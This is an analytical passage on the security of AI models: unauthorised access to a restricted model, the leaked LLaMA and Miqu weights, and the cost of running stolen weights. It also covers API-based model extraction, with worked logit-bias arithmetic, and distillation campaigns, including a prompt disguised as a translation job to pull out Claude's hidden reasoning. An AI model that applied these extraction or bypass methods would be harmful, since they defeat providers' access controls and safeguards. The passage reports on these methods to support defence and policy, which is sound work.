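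Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group also supplied screenshots and gave a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, though it wouldn't show how they gained access.

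The group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained in an earlier breach of Mercor, a company that supplies workers for AI training.

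Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of activity outside the vendor's environment. It did not confirm the contractor's role, the guess or the date access began. In late April, VKTR, a news site about AI at work, noted that Anthropic had not said how the group got in, whether anyone had revoked the access, or whether the group had used the model's offensive abilities.

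Members of the group reportedly said they were curious about unreleased models and had used Mythos only for harmless tasks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* repeats Bloomberg's report that they avoided cyberattacks. They had an obvious reason to say so, and only logs of their requests could show whether it was true.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies, and that if a random forum could get in, China already had. His estimate of thousands is reasonable, since around 50 organisations, many of them very large, were using the model. His claim about China is a guess, because this incident depended on knowing someone with a suitable login, and Lindner offered no evidence that anyone in China had one, though a well-funded intelligence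 service may have better means than a group of hobbyists.

### A valid account and permission to use a model

Logging in to a service doesn't entitle a customer to every model on it, because authentication and authorisation are separate checks. If *m* is the requested model and *w*ₘ its weights, a service with several models should compute:

> *A*(*t*, *m*, *x*) = *f*ₘ(*x*; *w*ₘ), if *t* is valid and its owner may use *m*
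>
> *A*(*t*, *m*, *x*) = refusal, otherwise

If the service checks only that *t* is valid, anyone with an ordinary account can use a restricted model by naming it. The name then works as a weak second password, because companies tend to name models to a pattern. If someone who knows the pattern can narrow the possibilities to 1,000, a program trying one a second will get through them all in about 17 minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 against protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system is designed.

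Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, said that access to Mythos came "reportedly by just changing a model name", according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*. The Next Web describes a guessed web address instead. The two accounts may be compatible, since some cloud platforms put the model's name in the address. But Fry was commenting as an outsider, and neither account establishes what the vendor's system checked.

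The contractor's account may have had no permission to use Mythos. If so, the vendor's environment failed to check which models each user could call. The remedy is to add that check and give users without permission the same refusal whether or not they guess correctly.

The account may also have had permission, because its owner's job was to evaluate Anthropic's models. The check on the model would then have worked as designed and still let the group in, and guessing the address would only have told them where to send requests. The remedy in that case is to make the login harder to share, for example by tying it to a particular device, and to look for one account in use from several places. Even then, no token check can stop a contractor from typing in questions for friends.

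A third possibility is that the vendor gave all its evaluators access to every Anthropic model when only some needed Mythos. The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of its vendor. That is plausible in all three cases, but Anthropic's brief statement doesn't show which is right.

Whoever controlled the credential could have cut the group off by revoking it, but the response was delayed because they didn't know which credential the group was using. According to Bloomberg's source, the group had been using Mythos regularly for the two weeks before the story appeared and still had access then. If the vendor's staff all shared one credential, revoking it would also have interrupted their legitimate work until Anthropic issued another.

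The group would keep any output it had already received from the model. Most of the harm that revocation can't reverse in the Jet Night case is a bill, but Mythos's output could include a description of a security flaw, which would remain useful to an attacker until the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the update. If Anthropic or the vendor logged the group's requests, they could check whether the model had found any such flaws and warn the makers.

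## LLaMA and Miqu: leaked weights run outside their owners' control

Revoking a credential could end the forum group's access to Mythos, but Meta and the French company Mistral could not cut off access to their leaked weights this way. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in January 2024, and strangers were soon running both on their own machines. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in, since each company had already given copies to a few outsiders it trusted.

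### LLaMA

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced four language models on 24 February, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The licence barred commercial use. Meta argued that few researchers had the resources to train and run large models, which held back work on faults such as bias and false statements. The programmer Willison (2023) quoted Meta's claim, from its paper, that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at a tenth of the size and could run on a single graphics processor.

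A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also sends pieces of it to others. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that copies spread quickly, and that someone had asked Meta to add the torrent link to its page for LLaMA's code. One user had the smallest model running by 4 March, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. Within weeks, a public script could download all four models in under 20 minutes.

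Meta did not name a culprit. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", though they had succeeded, and defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. On 20 March Meta also sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright notice against the download script and other users' copies of it. On Hugging Face, osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had asked the site to take down a page for distributing LLaMA without permission. Such requests work against a company that runs a website but do little against a torrent, because the files sit on the computers of everyone sharing them.

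After the leak, Meta's licence still restrained careful users but did little to stop people who wanted to misuse the model. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

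In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter, published by Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), lists some early uses of LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had taken the Alpaca chatbot offline after it gave wrong and troubling answers. These uses are mild compared with the malware and bomb-making instructions that CyberScoop had raised concerns about in March. But the letter came only three months later, and someone who runs a model at home to write scam emails leaves no record that the senators could have found.

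Meta stayed committed to open research after the leak. It had told reporters that it would continue, according to Fortune (2023), and VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the senators' letter but reaffirmed the commitment to staff. Later that year Meta released a successor, Llama 2, much more widely. The leak therefore harmed Meta less than it would have harmed a company whose business depended on keeping its weights private.

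### Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded the files for a language model of about 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b, and someone posted a link on 4chan the same day. The model did unusually well in users' tests. According to VentureBeat, people connected it to Mistral because its page specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", a Mistral model stored at reduced precision.

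Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that the model was his company's and blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly offer a model to a few selected customers, and had finished the main part of the training in September 2023. So the customer was allowed to hold the weights, and its employee was presumably allowed to use them, but neither was allowed to publish them.

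Mensch added that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify where a file or its output came from. The watermark did not stop the model from running. It may have helped Mistral find the customer, though Mensch didn't say so.

Mistral took the leak more lightly than Meta had. Mensch proposed an edit to the files' Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*, rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove them. One user replied that the model was stolen and that Mistral could have made copyright claims or sued. Mistral had reasons to be relaxed, since Mensch described the model as old and hinted at better ones to come. The leak also advertised the company's work. The Decoder reported that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, in most early tests by users, and that only GPT-4 did better on one benchmark.

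miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page still offered all three files about a year later. By then, other users had made new models from them. 152334H converted the largest file to the 16-bit format that training software commonly uses. *Senku 70B Full GGUF* is a version that another user trained further. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* involved no further training. It stacks three overlapping blocks of 40 layers, taken from Miqu's 80 layers (the successive stages of its calculation), to give 120 layers and about 103 billion parameters. Its page credits Mistral with the original and advises visitors to use the company's newer official models.

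A company, Featherless AI, also began to host a converted version of the leaked model for customers. Its listing, *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), was still up in June 2026. Those customers use access tokens issued by Featherless, and Mistral can't revoke them.

### Confirmed thefts since 2024

No leading AI company appears to have confirmed a leak of a top model's weights since Miqu. The closest case is a break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers.

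The attack had two stages. On 6 October 2026, intruders used stolen internal credentials to read keys that a small number of customers had stored for testing jobs. On 23 October, intruders broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the exposed information included a few customers' unfinished model weights. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights, while *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions only "AI-related data".

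None of the three names a leading laboratory's model among the losses. The word "unfinished" suggests that the weights were saved partway through customers' own training jobs, so they may be worth little to anyone else. According to 杨, the criminals wanted access tokens to resell, so the weights may have been a by-product of an LLMjacking attack. Fireworks revoked the stolen credentials and removed excess permissions, which helps keep the intruders out but does not affect any weights they may have copied.

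The lack of confirmed thefts is only modest evidence that top models are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the theft, and a government that stole weights for its own use would have strong reason to keep it secret. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because someone posted the weights publicly. In 2024, RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the best models of its time, citing press reports on these two leaks.

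### What Meta and Mistral could no longer do

Meta could remove a researcher from its approved list, and Mistral could end a customer's early access, but either step would only prevent further downloads from the company. Suppose Meta approves a researcher, the researcher gives a friend a copy of the weights, and Meta then cancels the approval. Both copies still work, because running the model doesn't require any check with Meta. The friend can also make more copies. Meta would have to find and delete every copy to undo the leak, and nobody could show that none were left.

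Meta also lost the ability to monitor how the model was used. The senators asked what Meta had done to track LLaMA's distribution and its use in fraud, and whether it had considered offering researchers an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead. Meta could search public websites for copies of the files, but it couldn't see what anyone typed into copies running on other people's computers.

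The senators also asked two models to write a note in which someone pretends to be the recipient's son and asks for money. OpenAI's ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote the note. Meta had released LLaMA as a general-purpose model for researchers to adapt and had apparently done little to make it refuse, so the leak had not removed a safeguard in this case. But if Meta had hosted LLaMA, it could have added a filter the day after reading the letter.

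Mistral had improved on Miqu before the leak, but the leaked copies had none of the improvements. One commenter on Mensch's proposed edit warned that an early-access model might have serious problems that Mistral had not yet fixed.

Billing mattered more to Mistral than to Meta, which had offered LLaMA free for research. Mistral was selling access to Mistral Medium, and the maker of Senku repeats a rumour that Miqu was an early version of that model. Someone who ran Miqu at home paid for hardware and electricity but paid Mistral nothing. The lost revenue is hard to estimate because many hobbyists would never have become customers.

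### How much memory a copy needs

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. If a model has *N* parameters and each takes *b* bits, then:

> storage in bytes = *N* × *b* / 8

The table applies this to LLaMA and two larger sizes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone can download it under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

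| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Largest LLaMA | 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |
| A one-trillion model | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The four LLaMA models together have 118 billion parameters, which take up 236 GB at 16 bits each. Downloading them at 200 MB a second takes just under 20 minutes, which matches the time the public script took.

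Running a model takes somewhat more memory than its weights alone, because the computer also has to hold the text so far and intermediate results. The user gHacks quoted needed about 22 GB to run the smallest LLaMA, whose weights take up 14 GB.

At 4 bits, the largest LLaMA is slightly too big for Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025 with 32 GB of memory. It fits on two of these cards, or on a desktop or laptop with 64 GB of memory that the graphics processor can share. Smaller models now do useful work on ordinary machines. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. By the formula, its 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

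Larger models need data-centre hardware. Nvidia's H100, a processor that many companies use for AI, has 80 GB of memory, and renting one cost very roughly $3 an hour in 2025, though rates vary a great deal between suppliers. At that price:

- The largest LLaMA at 4 bits fits on one H100, for $3 an hour.
- The one-trillion model at 4 bits fits on eight, which is one standard server, for $24 an hour or $576 a day.
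- Kimi K3 at 4 bits needs at least 18. Three servers of eight would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,730 a day.

Solaiman and colleagues estimated that eight processors would cost $200,000 to buy. At this rental price, the same sum would rent eight for nearly a year. A thief can therefore run a stolen one-trillion-parameter model for a week for about $4,000, plus the time it takes to set up.

### Quantisation

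Developers usually train models using 16 bits or more for most of their numbers. Quantisation means storing the finished weights with fewer bits, by rounding each one to the nearest of a small set of values. A typical method divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a step size *s* for each block. It then replaces each weight *w* with a whole number *q*, and the software multiplies back when it needs the weight:

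> *q* = round(*w* / *s*), and the restored weight is *s* × *q*

Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, for instance −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a block is 0.28, a step of 0.04 lets the file store it as exactly 7. A weight of 0.13 in the same block is 3.25 steps, so the file stores 3 and the software reads it back as 0.12. As long as the weights stay within range, rounding changes each one by at most half a step, or 0.02 here.

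Two bits can represent only four whole numbers, such as −2, −1, 0 and 1. The step in this block then has to be 0.28, so the weight of 0.13 rounds to zero. One such error hardly matters, but a model adds up the effects of billions of weights, and quality generally falls faster as the number of bits gets very low.

The step sizes take up space too. If every block of 32 weights has a 16-bit step, each weight costs an extra half bit, and a nominal 4-bit file uses 4.5 bits per weight. Many formats also keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Miqu is a good example. Featherless AI lists the model at 69 billion parameters, and miqudev posted it in three sizes:

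| Nominal precision | File size | Actual bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |
| 4 bits | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| 5 bits | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |

The simple formula would give 34.5 GB for the 4-bit file, about 7 GB less than its real size. The 4-bit figures in the earlier table are therefore a little too low, and a one-trillion-parameter model in Miqu's 4-bit format would take about 600 GB.

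Quantising a model to 4 bits reduces its quality only slightly. The makers of one 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B reported that it kept 99% of the original's performance across a range of benchmarks. Losses on particular tasks can be larger than that figure suggests, so it is better evidence of general usefulness than of performance on, say, long mathematical proofs. Miqu also suggests that quantised models remain useful, because it impressed users who had only seen it in quantised form, although nobody outside Mistral and its customers could measure how much better the original was.

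The 16-bit version by 152334H is about 138 GB, nearly three times the size of the file it came from, but it holds the same rounded values in a larger format, because rounding can't be reversed. Some people at the time called it "unquantized", which is true only of the format. The conversion was still useful because it let people train the model further, as the maker of Senku did.

Smaller files also make theft easier. RAND argued that the size of leading models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. But a thief who can run a program next to the weights could quantise them first, then move about 500 GB instead of two terabytes.

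### The objection that stolen weights are useless on their own

Stolen weights are a file of numbers that does nothing by itself. RAND lists two prerequisites for using them, computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. A thief also needs software, but RAND doesn't list it, presumably because a competent engineer who knows the architecture can write it or adapt what others have published.

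LLaMA and Miqu support this reply less than they seem to. Meta had published LLaMA's code and a paper describing the model, so people who obtained the leaked weights had almost nothing to work out. Miqu was a retrained Llama 2, whose architecture was also public, and its files came in GGUF, a format that stores the architecture's settings next to the weights. Free programs could load these files and generate text. A thief with the weights of a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic might have no published code, architecture description or compatible software to use.

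The thief could still work out much of the architecture from the weights, because a model's files normally divide them into named tables whose sizes reflect its structure. A table with 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns probably has one row for each text token in the model's vocabulary, with 8,192 numbers representing each token. A group of tables that repeats 80 times probably means the model has 80 layers. Some settings don't show up in the sizes, such as how many parallel parts each layer splits its work into, but the thief can try the likely values, and a wrong one will usually produce gibberish.

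Running stolen weights would be harder if the architecture were unlike any public one, or if the provider had rearranged the weights for its own chips. The thief would also need the list that matches text tokens to numbers, which engineers usually store near the weights. An insider who steals the weights may well take that list and the inference code too, since both are much smaller. The architecture seems likely to delay a skilled team by days or weeks rather than stop it.

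Hardware is a stronger obstacle, at least for the largest models. To produce one text token, a computer has to read every weight that the calculation uses. If those weights take up *S* gigabytes and the computer reads *B* gigabytes a second, one conversation can't go faster than *B*/*S* text tokens a second. A hobbyist might keep a model with one trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each (500 GB in total), on a fast home drive that reads 7 GB a second. If the model uses all its weights for every text token, each one takes at least 71 seconds, and an answer of 1,000 text tokens takes about 20 hours. Eight H100s together read about 27,000 GB a second, which raises the limit to more than 50 text tokens a second.

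Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each text token, so the hobbyist may not have to wait as long. Still, the objection is right that a stolen copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would be of little use to most individuals. Running it properly means connecting several servers and keeping them working together, and serving thousands of customers would take far more machines and staff.

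The objection is much weaker for a company, a government or an organised criminal group, which can pay $1,730 a day. Criminals may not even have to pay, because thieves who run up AI bills on a victim's cloud account can often rent processors there too, within the cloud company's limits. Know-how is also getting easier to find. Moonshot AI released software for running Kimi K3 along with the weights, so engineers anywhere can legally practise on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model before they run a stolen one.

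Hardware becomes even less of an obstacle over time, because the thief can keep the files until machines get cheaper, but the weights also lose value as they age. Few people would now choose the original LLaMA over a free model from 2026, so a thief who has to wait years for affordable hardware may end up with a model no better than those anyone can download.

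## Copying a model through permitted queries

LLaMA and Miqu leaked because people who had the files passed them on. A customer of a hosted model never has the files, but every answer depends on the weights, so someone who collects enough answers can learn something about them. In 2024, researchers used this method, called model extraction, to work out most of one layer of some OpenAI models. Distillation copies a model's abilities, possibly without revealing anything about its weights. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models through many millions of queries.

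### How output scores reveal a model's hidden size

A language model's last step turns a short list of numbers into a long one. The earlier layers process an input *x* and produce a hidden vector *g*(*x*), which contains *h* numbers. The model then multiplies this vector by a matrix *W*, which has *h* columns and one row for each text token in the vocabulary:

> *z* = *W* *g*(*x*)

The result, *z*, contains a score for every text token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. In the largest LLaMA, *h* is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 text tokens, so *W* is about four times as tall as it is wide.

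A toy model shows why this shape matters. Its vocabulary has four text tokens, A to D, and its hidden vector has only two numbers.

| Text token | Row of *W* | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The hidden vectors for the three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). A customer sees only the scores, not these vectors or *W*. The scores for prompt 3 equal the scores for prompt 2 plus twice the scores for prompt 1. The scores for any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two columns, because the model computes all four scores from two hidden numbers. The customer can conclude that *h* is 2. With a real model, the customer keeps collecting columns of scores until each new column is a combination of earlier ones, then counts the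 independent columns.

Because of rounding, the combinations never match perfectly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data. The contributions drop sharply once the real directions run out and only rounding errors remain. The team tested this on six open models with known hidden sizes, and five of their estimates were within one of the true size. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

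The same scores also reveal most of what is in *W*. In the toy example, the customer can treat the first two columns of scores as a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This is the true *W* multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix *G*, whose columns are the hidden vectors for prompts 1 and 2. The customer's matrix produces the same scores as *W* if the hidden vectors change to compensate:

> *W* *g* = (*W* *G*)(*G*⁻¹ *g*)

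The customer can't tell from the scores which version the provider uses, so the attack recovers *W* only up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*.

### What the 2024 attacks recovered

Commercial services did not return full lists of scores. But OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely text tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen text tokens, for instance to stop a model from using a particular word. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to get the missing scores.

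Let *r* be the likeliest text token after some prompt, and let *i* be one that would normally be too unlikely to make the top five. The customer adds a large bias *B* to the score of *i*, which pushes it onto the list. The service then reports these log-probabilities:

> *y*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ + *B* − *S*
>
> *y*ᵣ = *z*ᵣ − *S*

Here *S* is the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary. The customer doesn't know *S*, but subtracting one line from the other removes it:

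> *z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − *B*

If the bias on *i* is 10 and the service reports −0.5 for *i* and −2.5 for *r*, the reported difference is 2. Subtracting the bias gives −8, so *i* originally scored 8 below *r*. The customer needs only the scores relative to *r*, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Each query reveals four scores this way. To find the hidden size, the customer needs a little more than *h* prompts and, for each one, the scores of a little more than *h* text tokens. For OpenAI's babbage, which has a hidden size of 2,048, this takes just over a million queries. The team's figure was under four million, at a cost of $2. Recovering the layer takes more queries, because the customer needs the score of every text token in the vocabulary.

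Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

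OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team chose not to recover the layers of the last three models in order to keep those weights secure, and it deleted the data it had collected.

This extracts real weights, but only a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, *W* contains about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. The attacker still doesn't know *G* or any of the layers that compute *g*(*x*), and can't run the model without them. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond the last layer, because the earlier ones involve steps that simple linear algebra can't undo, but they invited others to try.

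Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of output probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The contributions dropped off between the 4,600th and 4,650th directions, which supports an upper limit on the hidden size. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would raise the estimate. From this they inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each text token, like other models of that width, though its total could be much larger. The exact hidden size is less certain than the upper limit because it relies on the power-of-two convention, which babbage-002, with a hidden size of 1,536, did not follow.

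Finlayson and colleagues thought that providers might do better to leave this access open. The space that a model's scores span works as a signature. In their tests with open models, it distinguished one saved version from those saved just before and after it. Customers could use the signature to detect an unannounced update. If a reseller passed on the probabilities, its customers could also check which model was answering, more precisely than by comparing the wording of replies.

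OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Even if a service hides the probabilities, customers who can add a bias can work out the scores by adjusting it until a different text token comes out on top. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo this would take 800,000 calls for each full set of scores, compared with 25,000 when the service shows probabilities. They knew of no method that worked once a provider removed the bias feature, though some customers had good uses for it. Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing the bias feature with a list of forbidden text tokens, or padding the last layer with fake dimensions so that an attacker measures the wrong size.

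### How distillation works

A competitor may want a model that can write code as well as Claude does. To build one, it needs Claude's answers, but it may not care how wide Claude's layers are.

The imitator starts with a model of its own, whose weights can be called *v*. It sends prompts *x* to the original and records the answers *y*. Then it adjusts *v* to make those answers more likely, by reducing the total:

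> loss(*v*) = −Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*; *v*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*; *v*) is the probability that the imitator's model gives to the original's answer, and the sum covers all the collected pairs. If the imitator's model gives an answer a probability of 1%, that answer adds 4.6 to the loss. Raising the probability to 50% cuts this to 0.7. The original's weights *w* don't appear in the formula and affect the result only through the answers, so the imitator doesn't need to know them and can even use a different architecture.

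Answers that show the original model's reasoning are especially valuable, because the new model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. An imitator can also use the original to grade the new model's attempts at a task, or to write training tasks.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's September report described five campaigns totalling nearly 200 million exchanges, most of them Alibaba's, according to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba,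 Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026).

| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | February |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | February |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | June |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | Not given | September |

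The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together.

DeepSeek made its small versions of R1 in January 2025 by training existing open models on about 800,000 examples. By that standard, 13 million exchanges could have a large effect on a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem small in number, although well-chosen reasoning examples can have a much larger effect than their number suggests.

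Buying answers is also cheap compared with doing research. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 text tokens, the output would cost about $2.3 million at the early-2025 price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The campaign reportedly targeted Opus models, which cost more, and longer answers would raise the total. Even several times $2.3 million is less than the $78 million RAND cited for training GPT-4.

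Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. In Moonshot's case, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. The evidence is detailed, but it comes from a competitor that hasn't published the underlying records.

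The methods had become more elaborate by September. Claude normally shows customers only a summary of its reasoning, and attackers looked for ways to get the full version. According to Сизов, one attacker disguised the request as a translation job, asking Claude to put its preceding working memory into Japanese. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that companies fed their own users' conversations into Claude and quietly rerouted some customers' requests to it. Those customers presumably thought they were using a Chinese model.

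### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of text tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

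According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

The most serious specific claim is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, had made the same accusation in July. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), offers some support. It mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, though its introduction doesn't name the company responsible.

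The section on DeepSeek is weaker because its dates don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, which could account for some of the mismatch. The Moonshot list also includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can distil without an access token or a false identity because OpenAI published its weights under a permissive licence.

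These errors make it harder to accept the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' work, though they don't disprove the campaigns themselves, for which Anthropic reports its own evidence. The agencies support their claim mainly by citing the campaigns' scale and sophistication. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the published figures don't measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without the American data.

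### Replies, and the dispute over theft

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed covered them. The Chinese government has replied to such accusations several times. After a White House memo made similar claims in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously. In September, China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

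American officials and witnesses often call distillation stealing. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to a House committee in April, discussed it as one of the ways Chinese companies "steal and subvert American AI". CyberScoop described the September advisory as an accusation of illegal distillation. But the agencies' own wording is narrower in places. They call distillation a legitimate research technique and say the companies' unauthorised access violated providers' terms of use.

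The case against calling this kind of copying theft is that the provider sold the answers and still has its weights. AI companies also routinely distil their own models, which they trained on other people's writing. A Fortune (2026) article on where theft ends and standard practice begins mentioned Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Copyright is also an awkward basis for a claim, because US law does not protect machine-written text with no human author.

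Trade secret law may suit the providers better. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act allows people to learn a secret by reverse engineering but not by misrepresentation. A customer who signs up honestly and then trains a model on the answers has a good argument that this is reverse engineering, even if it breaks the contract, but the argument is much weaker for someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names. A provider would still have to persuade a court that abilities anyone can observe by using the model count as a secret.

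ClawBeat lists stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys among the alleged means of access, and using them would be unlawful whatever courts decide about distillation. "Breach of terms" seems the safer description of the other alleged conduct until a court rules otherwise. None of it is weight theft, because nobody obtained a copy of Claude's files.

### Limits on each credential

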